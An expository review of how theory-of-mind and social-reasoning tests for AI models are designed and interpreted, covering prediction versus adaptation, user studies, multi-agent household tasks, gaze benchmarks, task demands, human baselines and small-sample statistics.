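In nearly all the tests so far, models answer questions about people, whereas live conversation and joint tasks test whether models adapt to the people they are dealing with. Suppose Dana tells a chatbot that she can't sleep and mentions that she gave up coffee a month ago. A tester could ask the model what Dana has already tried, or could look at the advice it gives her. A model that correctly answers that she gave up coffee, but then advises her to give it up, passes the first test and fails the second.

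A test can use real conversations without being interactive. For *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 videos of people talking with a small tabletop robot. In one, the robot continues its face-recognition step after the person has left the room. Models have to detect such errors and suggest what the robot should have done, but their answers don't affect what the person does next.

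### Predicting a move and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. They argue that tests borrowed from human psychology measure only the literal kind and are therefore "broken" for language models. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's behavior will also use the prediction. Models are less consistent, as the SimpleToM stories and the Director Task also suggest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this inconsistency the "knowing-doing gap".

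Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. Suppose the partner has played rock 20 times in a row. A model should predict rock again, and should therefore play paper. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the number of points a player gives up by not making the best move:

regret per round = (points from the best moves − points actually won) ÷ number of rounds

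Against rock, the regret is 0 for paper, 1 for rock and 2 for scissors. A model that plays all three equally often has an average regret of 1. The table compares three models with a simple program that counts the partner's past moves and learns which responses win.

| | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
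| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 nearly always predicted its partner's move correctly but played about as well as a random player. Choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability is the standard strategy because no opponent can exploit it, but against someone who always plays rock, it scores lower on average than always playing paper.

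The best reply to Riemer and colleagues is that a model can lose this game for reasons unrelated to its partner. They told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, its partner's next move, so it had nothing to infer. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times the counting program's. It must have had trouble choosing its own move, perhaps because of the long record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

The high prediction scores aren't good evidence of theory of mind either, because a language model can get them by continuing a text that keeps repeating the same word. When Mixtral had to reason before predicting, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. The counting program also adapts well without representing a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define the ability by the problem it solves. Their measure is therefore useful for choosing a model to work with people, but less useful for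 finding out whether the model reasons about them.

The DeepSeek model showed the reverse pattern, playing well but predicting poorly. However, its regret rose to 0.91 with a partner whose moves depended on the model's own, so a good score with one partner may not carry over to another.

Riemer and colleagues also consider uses for which prediction is enough, such as telling a manager how a client is likely to react and letting the manager decide what to do. They reply that people often judge how reliable an AI is when deciding how much to let it act alone, and that literal tests can mislead them about its reliability. That is a good reason not to use a question-answering score to predict how a model will behave. But "broken" is too strong a word for a test meant only to measure what a model can infer.

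### Whether better test scores help users

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether test scores predict performance in use. The researchers applied four methods meant to improve theory of mind to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the methods are prompts, one that has the model anticipate what the user will need next and one that has it consider the user's knowledge and goals. The other two train the model further on belief stories, either by having it imitate correct answers or by rewarding correct answers through reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

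They then tested each version on belief stories and on simulated conversations built from existing data sets. Some conversations had a definite goal, such as solving a math problem, editing a document or writing code, while others were about emotional support. Finally, 100 people ranked replies from the models. The table shows the main results.

| Version | Belief stories (% correct) | Problem-solving chats (% correct) | Counseling chats (average rating) | Average rank from users (lower is better) |
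|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 83.2 | 7.37 | 2.53 |
| with anticipation prompt | 50.7 | 83.4 | 7.58 | 2.48 |
| with perspective prompt | 51.3 | 82.6 | 7.58 | 2.43 |
| with imitation training | 52.0 | 83.3 | 7.40 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 71.4 | 7.37 | 3.09 |
| with anticipation prompt | 38.8 | 71.0 | 7.39 | 2.97 |
| with perspective prompt | 37.5 | 69.9 | 7.49 | 2.88 |
| with imitation training | 38.1 | 69.6 | 7.36 | 2.98 |
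| with reinforcement learning | not reported | 70.8 | 7.38 | 3.08 |

No method significantly improved problem-solving, editing or coding. In the counseling chats, the two prompts gave GPT-4o small but statistically significant gains, and the perspective prompt did the same for Llama. Both kinds of training significantly lowered Llama's ethics ratings.

These results are weaker evidence against static tests than they appear, because most of the static gains were small too, and we shouldn't expect a method that barely changes test scores to change conversations much. GPT-4o improved by at most three percentage points on the belief stories. On a second set of stories, the perspective prompt slightly lowered both models' scores.

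The exception is reinforcement learning, which raised Llama's score on the second set from 60.5% to 80.6%. But the trained model's problem-solving score fell slightly, its counseling ratings hardly changed, and users ranked it about the same as the original. This is the study's best evidence that a large gain on stories may not carry over to conversation. However, the training also used belief stories, so the model may have learned to handle such stories without learning much about people.

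### What the user study could detect

Each of the 100 participants chose a topic they could relate to, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping. Half saw replies from the four versions of GPT-4o, and the other half from the five versions of Llama. They ranked the anonymous replies in each of three rounds, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best.

Random rankings would average 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama, and every version's average was close to that. Gong and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). W was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = .52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = .94).

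They calculated that 37 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a W of 0.10 among four versions, and they had 50. But a W of 0.10 is a fairly strong preference. If one version were better and the other three equally good, people would have to prefer the better one to each of the others about 70% of the time to produce it. By the same method, a study with 50 people would miss a 60–40 preference roughly two times in three. An improvement of that size could matter a lot to a company with millions of users. A large shared preference is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

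Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for users to notice. That may be right, but a low W can also mean that people noticed the differences and disagreed about which reply was better. The participants' comments offer some support for this second explanation. Some wanted sympathy before advice, while others found such replies too long and wanted a list of things to do. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could show people the same replies again later. People with real preferences should rank them in much the same order.

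The procedure also limited what the models could show, because no version had a whole conversation of its own. Every version continued a conversation containing whichever replies the participant had liked best. If one version had asked a good question in the first round, the others could have used the answer in the second. The ranking is therefore a fair comparison of single replies but a poor test of whether a model learns about someone over a conversation. No real users took part in the problem-solving tasks, where misunderstanding what someone needs could have had measurable consequences.

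### Household tasks with private facts

Joint tasks have clearer outcomes than counseling chats. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of usually two or three AI agents in simulated homes, where they move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

In one task, a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. The first agent knows this but can't enter the kitchen. The second knows where the frame is, and the third knows neither fact. The first agent has to realize the others don't know which cabinet is right and tell one of them in time. In one run, it spent 15 turns on other things. The second agent guessed cabinet 40 and sent the third there with the frame. By the time the first agent gave the right number, the third had no messages left and the run was ending.

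After each run, the agents answered questions about what their teammates knew. On the hard tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, averaged 45% on these questions, but no model succeeded at the same task in all three attempts. Requiring three successes is stricter than taking an average, but the gap is still large for single attempts, in which the models completed about 5% of the tasks.

On the standard set, however, the models on average completed about 19% of tasks and scored about 19% on the belief questions. Gemini Pro did better at completing tasks (39%) than at answering the questions (28%).

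The gap on the hard set may be largely due to how Juneja and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if a model failed it with private information but completed it when every agent knew everything. To make new tasks, they gave an AI examples that were mostly earlier failures, with a larger share of failures for the hard set. They didn't select for wrong answers to the belief questions in the same way. Completion rates on the hard set are therefore low partly because of this selection, and can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail in ordinary joint work.

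A model asked about its beliefs at the end of a run may know that its teammate needed the cabinet number, but may not have realized it when a message would have helped. Asking during the run would better test whether the model had the belief and failed to use it, though the question might remind it to send the message.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. One agent twice tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach. Another repeatedly asked its partner to put down a bowl in a kitchen the partner couldn't enter. Both look like failures to consider the other agent's situation. The picture-frame case is less clear, because the first agent may have known the others lacked the number and just planned its time badly.

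Checking that agents can complete a task when they all have the same information rules out problems with moving around the house. But sharing the information also removes most of the need to communicate, so the check doesn't separate social reasoning from planning. When Juneja and colleagues allowed the private information to include advice on whom to tell and when, the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Working out what to communicate was therefore part of the difficulty, but other problems probably remained. They report no human scores, so we don't know how well people would do with so few messages.

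### Guiding or misleading a partner

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) studies a smaller joint task that also involves gaze, movement and facial expressions. Two agents are in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. The first agent knows which one and must either help the second agent find the money or mislead it. The agents move and show expressions for ten rounds, with a spoken question and answer in every third round. After the last round, the box nearest to the second agent opens.

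The first agent has to work out how its behavior will look to the second and give signals that point to the intended box. The second has to interpret those signals, decide whether to trust them, and move. Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, 200 times each, and found failures at both stages. Most models gave no clear signals. As the first agent, InternVL3.5-14B usually moved and looked towards the right box, but as the second it didn't reliably follow such signals. A score based only on which box opened would have missed its success as the first agent.

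A guide's score again depends on its partner, which can ignore good signals or happen to favor the right box when the signals are bad. Several of the models tended to choose the same box whatever the signals were. Pairing every model with the same scripted partner, first as guide and then as follower, would make the scores easier to compare.

The paper's main measures cover the agents' movements, gaze, expressions and final choices, but not whether the second agent knew which box the first was indicating. So despite the paper's title, they don't show whether the models had correct beliefs that they failed to act on. Yan and colleagues also found that replacing the picture with a blank image barely changed two models' outcomes, and concluded that the models make little use of visual social signals. But the prompt already listed the positions of the agents and boxes and the directions the agents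 faced, so the models didn't need much of what the picture showed.

A system that Yan and colleagues had built earlier, with a separate component for reasoning about other minds, succeeded in both roles. This shows that the game is playable, but not that other models need such a component, because the system differs from them in many other ways. No people played the game for comparison. The 11 models are small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, so the results don't apply to the strongest models of 2026.

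### Understanding a person or just being helpful

A conversation can go well even if the model infers nothing about the user. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, the user writes only "slapped a bug off". The original GPT-4o offers to answer questions about bugs. With the anticipation prompt, it suggests identifying the bug, cleaning the area, checking for bites and preventing future encounters. This is more helpful, but the same advice would suit almost anyone who had slapped a bug. The prompt includes instructions to give "helpful, accurate, and comprehensive" answers and to attend to the user's needs, so either instruction could explain the higher counseling ratings.

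Politeness can also look like understanding. Participants liked replies that made them feel "heard", and a burned-out manager in the study got four replies that all began by acknowledging that things were tough. Such an opening fits nearly everybody who brings a problem to a chatbot. Participants also complained about failures that a kind tone can't hide: models would "just jump into solutions", repeat advice participants had already tried, or recommend professional help because they had mentioned feeling "down".

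Swapping replies between users can help separate adaptation from general helpfulness. Suppose Dana and Lee both ask how to sleep better, but only Dana has already given up coffee. Each then rates the reply to their own message and the reply to the other's, without knowing which is which. If both users rate the two replies equally, the model has probably given good general advice. If each prefers their own, the model has used something about the person. It may still have just repeated a detail from their message rather than inferred what they needed, so the best test cases would be those in which the user never states the important fact outright.

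## Why one model can pass one design and fail the other

A model sometimes scores well on one test and badly on another because the tests contain different mixes of easy and hard items. The difference in scores doesn't by itself show that the model reasons better about one kind of material.

### How the mix of pictures changes a score

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, the source of the tabletop gaze test, give the numbers needed to work this out. The specialized system Gaze-LLE chose the right object in 62.82% of the congruent photographs, in which the actor's head and eyes pointed the same way, and in 15.65% of the incongruent ones. Suppose another test contains both kinds, and q is the share of congruent pictures. If Gaze-LLE is as accurate on each kind as it was at the table, then

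expected accuracy = q × 62.82% + (1 − q) × 15.65%

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for Gaze-LLE after its extra training, which raised the two scores to 70.00% and 34.15%.

| Share of congruent pictures | Expected accuracy | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.8% | 70.0% |
| 95% | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| 80% | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 39.2% | 52.1% |
| 0% | 15.7% | 34.2% |

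Reducing the share of congruent pictures from 95% to 50% lowers the same system's score by 21 percentage points. A test made up mostly of congruent pictures also hides progress on incongruent ones. The extra training more than doubled Gaze-LLE's accuracy on incongruent photographs, but that improvement would add less than one point to its score on a test with 95% congruent pictures.

The proportion of congruent pictures in a test can even change which system scores higher. Suppose one system relies on head direction and gets 90% of congruent pictures and 5% of incongruent ones right, while another gets 70% of both right. The first would win by 86% to 70% if 95% of the pictures were congruent, but lose by 48% to 70% if half were. Both rankings are correct, so a buyer would need to know how often people's heads and eyes point in different directions where the system will be used.

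The formula assumes only two kinds of picture, each equally hard in both tests. But real mismatches vary in size, and a kitchen has different objects and more context than a bare table. The two accuracies are also uncertain by several points, because they come from about 450 test photographs divided among four groups.

The natural photographs, in which the actor held his head however he liked, provide a rough check. Gaze-LLE scored 65.22% on them before the extra training. That score gives an impossible q of 105% in the formula, so chance or some other difference made these photographs slightly easier than the congruent ones. The result still suggests that misleading head positions were uncommon when the actor could move freely, but it comes from only one man, who was following instructions to look at things.

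The mix of pictures can't explain everything, either. Even with only congruent pictures, Gaze-LLE would score 63%, while people got 89% of the pilot photographs right. The calculation shows that the mix alone could produce a large gap between two tests, but not that it caused the gap between Gaze-LLE's results at the table and on internet photographs.

### Rival explanations

A failure on a laboratory-style test has three main explanations, and so does a success on a real-world test. Each explanation implies a prediction that a tester can check.

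| Result | Possible explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory failure | The model lacks the ability | It succeeds on new items that need the same inference once the question or answer format is simpler |
| Laboratory failure | The material is unfamiliar | It fails just as often when the same inference comes up in familiar settings |
| Laboratory failure | The task makes other demands | It passes a control with the same instructions and format that doesn't need the inference |
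| Real-world success | The model has the ability | It gives the same answer after the tester changes the deciding cue, and with it the right answer |
| Real-world success | It recalls the item | It does equally well on new, unpublished items of the same kind |
| Real-world success | It uses a shortcut | It stays right when the shortcut points to a wrong answer |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a check that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others. Sorting them out can take years, as shown by a dispute about infants that Melanie Mitchell retells as a lesson for AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

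In 2007, psychologists showed infants a wooden circle struggling to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helpful triangle, and the psychologists concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012, another team noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle helped it. When they varied which scene had the bounce, the infants tended to choose the shape from that scene, and when both scenes had one, they chose the two shapes equally often. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that differences in the new scenes might have hidden the circle's goal. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

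Mitchell says such exchanges are rare in AI research. The two Director Task studies, published two months apart in 2026, are an encouraging exception.

Clever Hans was a horse famous in the early 1900s for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading people's expressions to tell when to stop, so the questions were unintentionally testing his social perception instead of his arithmetic.

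Asking a model for its reasons can help expose this sort of success. Mitchell's group gave reasoning models puzzles that required working out a rule and applying it to a grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A tester could similarly ask a model which moment in a film clip supports its answer. The stated reason might not be the real one, so the tester should also edit out that moment and see whether the answer changes.

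### What a system knows and what it shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can work out, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know something about gravity that they are too clumsy to show when handling objects.

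Better testing can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. To test this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes the vocal tract a much less likely explanation.

The claim that a model failed because of a performance problem, rather than a lack of ability, is worth taking seriously only if someone can identify the obstacle, remove it and see the score rise. Without this check, a defender of AI could excuse any failure the same way. Even if the score does rise, the original failure still matters to anyone who has to use the model with the obstacle in place.

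Task demands are obstacles of this sort. Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate them with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds task demands, because a child must also understand the story.

One study compared high-demand and low-demand versions of four tests on 13 open models from five families, none newer than early 2024. In the grammar test, for instance, the high-demand version asked the model which of two sentences was more correct. The low-demand version compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, so the model didn't have to understand a question. Models generally did better with fewer demands, and the difference was usually larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar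 and word prediction, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a separate comparison, one model showed its abilities earlier in training when tested on the low-demand versions.

None of these tests involved social reasoning, and today's strongest models would easily understand the grammar question. But wording still affects much newer models. Guo and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to their Director Task prompt, saying that a computer program had drawn the picture. The share of replies in which GPT-6 Luna correctly reported the director's view but chose the hidden block fell by 13 percentage points.

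Reducing demands can also bring back shortcuts. In another comparison, Hu and Frank reasonably treat choosing between given answers as less demanding than producing one. But the options can reveal the answer, as text-only controls have shown for several video tests. A tester who can't avoid both problems could run the test in both formats and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Doing a different task from the one set

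Sometimes a model consistently performs a different task from the one it was given. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, studied this with the n-back task, a common test of working memory. A person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter n places earlier. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5 did worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and had concluded that its working memory was limited, much like people's.

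Hu and Lewis had the models name the two letters they were comparing, so a wrong answer would show which earlier letter a model had used. Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time in the 1-back task but only 9% of the time in the 2-back task. In the 2-back task, it almost always compared each letter with the one just before it, as the 1-back task requires.

Gemma 2 27B began by doing the 2-back task but drifted into doing the 1-back task about halfway through. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it gave 1-back responses even more often. Llama 3.1 70B got 99% right on the 2-back task and still found the right letter 57% of the time when it was ten places back.

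In a version modeled on practice with human participants, the models saw short sequences and got feedback after each answer. In ten attempts, Qwen never gave two correct answers in a row. Hu and Lewis conclude that it didn't understand the task, but a model that understood it and couldn't look back two letters might also use the previous one instead. They show conclusively that the low score didn't measure the size of a memory store. If a person made errors this systematic, the experimenter would suspect a misunderstanding and explain the task again.

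Their method would work well in social tests. A tester can count the wrong answers and also check whether they correctly answer some other question. In FlipSet, models usually gave the characters as the camera saw them, which is the right answer to "What is on the card?" In the Director Task, some models chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it. Practice items could then show whether a model is attempting the right task. These items should use the same wording as the test but not require taking another person's view, or they would teach the skill the test is meant to measure.

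### Whether people took the same test

A human score can be as misleading as a model's. Zhang, Feng and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, which gave them less reason to study a difficult photograph than a bonus for correct answers would have. The researchers mixed seven very easy photographs into the test to catch people who weren't paying attention. Some participants missed at least one, but the researchers kept them in the results. Those who missed none got about 99% right on other equally easy photographs. Leaving out everyone else would probably have raised the human average and widened the gap between people and models.

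Studies make this choice differently, and neither option is wrong. The missing-ball study excluded people who failed such checks, while some of the film and video tests took their human scores from a few experts or the researchers themselves. A "human score" can therefore come from groups as different as distracted strangers and the people who wrote the questions.

Preparation also differs, since people usually practice before taking the Director Task, while a model gets only a paragraph of text. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people get tired, whereas researchers can run an algorithm through as many trials as they like. GPT-5.2 saw each of the 1,360 main photographs 16 times, with a different prompt each time.

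In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models written versions of 13 psychology tasks and, unusually, listed what they had changed in each. In several tasks, they removed time limits or left earlier material visible. Models beat people at repeating nine digits, 75% to 33%, because the models could still see the digits, so the result doesn't measure memory.

In the false-belief task, the models answered the same written items as people had, averaging 77.2% to people's 98.3%. This comparison is fairer than most, although the models' average includes some very small models, and the items were already published.

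The n-back results in *CogBattery* show why errors matter as well as averages. Both people and models were more likely to wrongly report a match when a letter had appeared recently but at the wrong distance. In the 2-back task, however, the models also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people, so looking only at the shared effect might make the models seem more humanlike than they were.

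To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These answers seem less strange given that the networks had to pick from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance. Similarly, showing people the models' grid of stills from the triangle animations would reveal how much of the gap is due to the format.

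Some differences between people and models remain even when the test is fair. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which is trivial for people. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at this task, even though they had the same two answers to choose from, and limited visual acuity didn't explain the result.

Another common mistake is comparing models with an ideal instead of with real people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, adults also make egocentric errors in the Director Task. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) similarly warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such comparisons.

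### How little twelve scenes settle

In the nine-model Director Task study by Zhang and colleagues, seven models chose the right block in none of the twelve scenes. It would be natural to conclude that they can't do the task at all. But if a model's true success rate is p and the scenes are independent, its chance of getting all twelve wrong is (1 − p)¹². The standard 95% interval extends up to the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

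upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 26%

So a model that gets a quarter of such scenes right could plausibly have scored zero. A model would have to fail 72 scenes in a row to bring the upper limit on its success rate below 5%.

Scoring by majority adds to the uncertainty. The researchers ran each scene three times and reported the majority result, so a model that was right once in three attempts got no credit. If the attempts were independent, a model that was right on a third of single attempts would get a majority right in only about 26% of scenes. Failing all twelve scenes is therefore compatible with that success rate.

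The scenes probably aren't independent samples either. A program generated all twelve from the same design, so a quirk in the drawing could affect all of them. If they represent only four distinct situations, the upper limit rises from 26% to 60%. Rerunning the same scenes doesn't fix this. Guo and colleagues did better in their follow-up by using 160 scenes and calculating uncertainty across scenes instead of replies, but those scenes also came from a single design.

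Twelve scenes are still enough to show a large difference between models. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve right, with an interval of 74% to 100%, so it clearly did better on these scenes than the models that scored zero. But Claude Opus 4.7 got only one right, which doesn't show that it is any better than the models with none.

### A design that separates familiarity from context

An old internet photograph is more likely than a new tabletop one to resemble the training data, and it also has more context. To separate the effects of familiarity and context, a tester needs four groups of pictures: new and minimal, new and rich, familiar and minimal, and familiar and rich.

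For gaze, researchers could restage published photographs of people in busy rooms and at bare tables, using new people and objects, and keep the new versions offline. Each new picture should match the old one in the angles of the head and eyes, the number of objects and the size of the eyes. All four groups (old and new pictures of each setting) also need the same share of congruent pictures, because an uneven mix could itself create a difference in results. The question, answer format and models must stay the same throughout, and human participants should see the same pictures.

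Old photographs may differ from new ones in other ways, and no outsider can be sure what a closed model trained on. With an open model, researchers could take new photographs of both kinds, pick half at random, and train a copy of the model on that half, without the answers. Because the split is random, the two halves should differ systematically only in whether the copy has seen them.

The scores below are invented to show how the results would be read.

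| | New, minimal | New, rich | Familiar, minimal | Familiar, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% | 85% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| People | 80% | 88% | 80% | 88% |

A study with only the first and last columns would find the same 35-point gap for both models. The middle columns show that the gap has different causes in the two models.

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. For Model A, rich pictures average 72.5% and minimal ones 52.5%, so the main effect of context is 20 points. The main effect of familiarity is 15 points. But these averages hide the most important result, which is that context adds 30 points when the pictures are familiar and only 10 when they are new. The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

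interaction = (85 − 55) − (60 − 50) = 20 points

Model A benefits from context mainly in familiar scenes, as it would if it were recalling them. Its score on familiar photographs would therefore be a poor guide to its performance in an unfamiliar kitchen. For Model B, context adds 30 points in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so the interaction between context and familiarity is zero. Familiarity adds only five points, so Model B should do nearly as well in an unfamiliar kitchen.

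Model B might still be using the context as a shortcut, for example by assuming that people look at whatever they are holding. To check, the researchers could arrange half the rich scenes so that the context suggests the wrong object. If Model B's advantage disappeared in those scenes, it would be guessing from the context rather than following anyone's eyes.

The human scores are used to check whether the restaged pictures are as hard as the familiar ones. People who haven't seen any of the pictures before should do equally well on both. If they do worse on the restaged ones, those pictures are probably harder, which would explain some of the apparent effect of familiarity. The pictures also need to be hard enough that no score comes close to 100%, because a model that is already at 95% has almost no room to improve, and that alone can create an interaction.

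This design needs far more than 12 scenes because an interaction combines the uncertainty of four scores. Model A's 20-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 53 points with 12 independent pictures in each group, about 18 with 100, and about 9 with 400.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did related work in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, using questions about where objects are, which involve no social reasoning. Their images were computer-made pictures, staged photographs and natural scenes from COCO, a public image collection. They didn't vary familiarity separately, so the natural scenes may also have been the most familiar.

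Researchers traced how five models represent the order of objects in simple images, and found that most of this information came from the part of the model that processes the image. Strengthening that signal in natural scenes corrected up to 55% of the answers the models had got wrong. A similar experiment on gaze could find the signal for eye direction in tabletop photographs and strengthen it in pictures of busy kitchens. If this reduced errors, the tabletop test would be measuring something that models can also use in kitchens.
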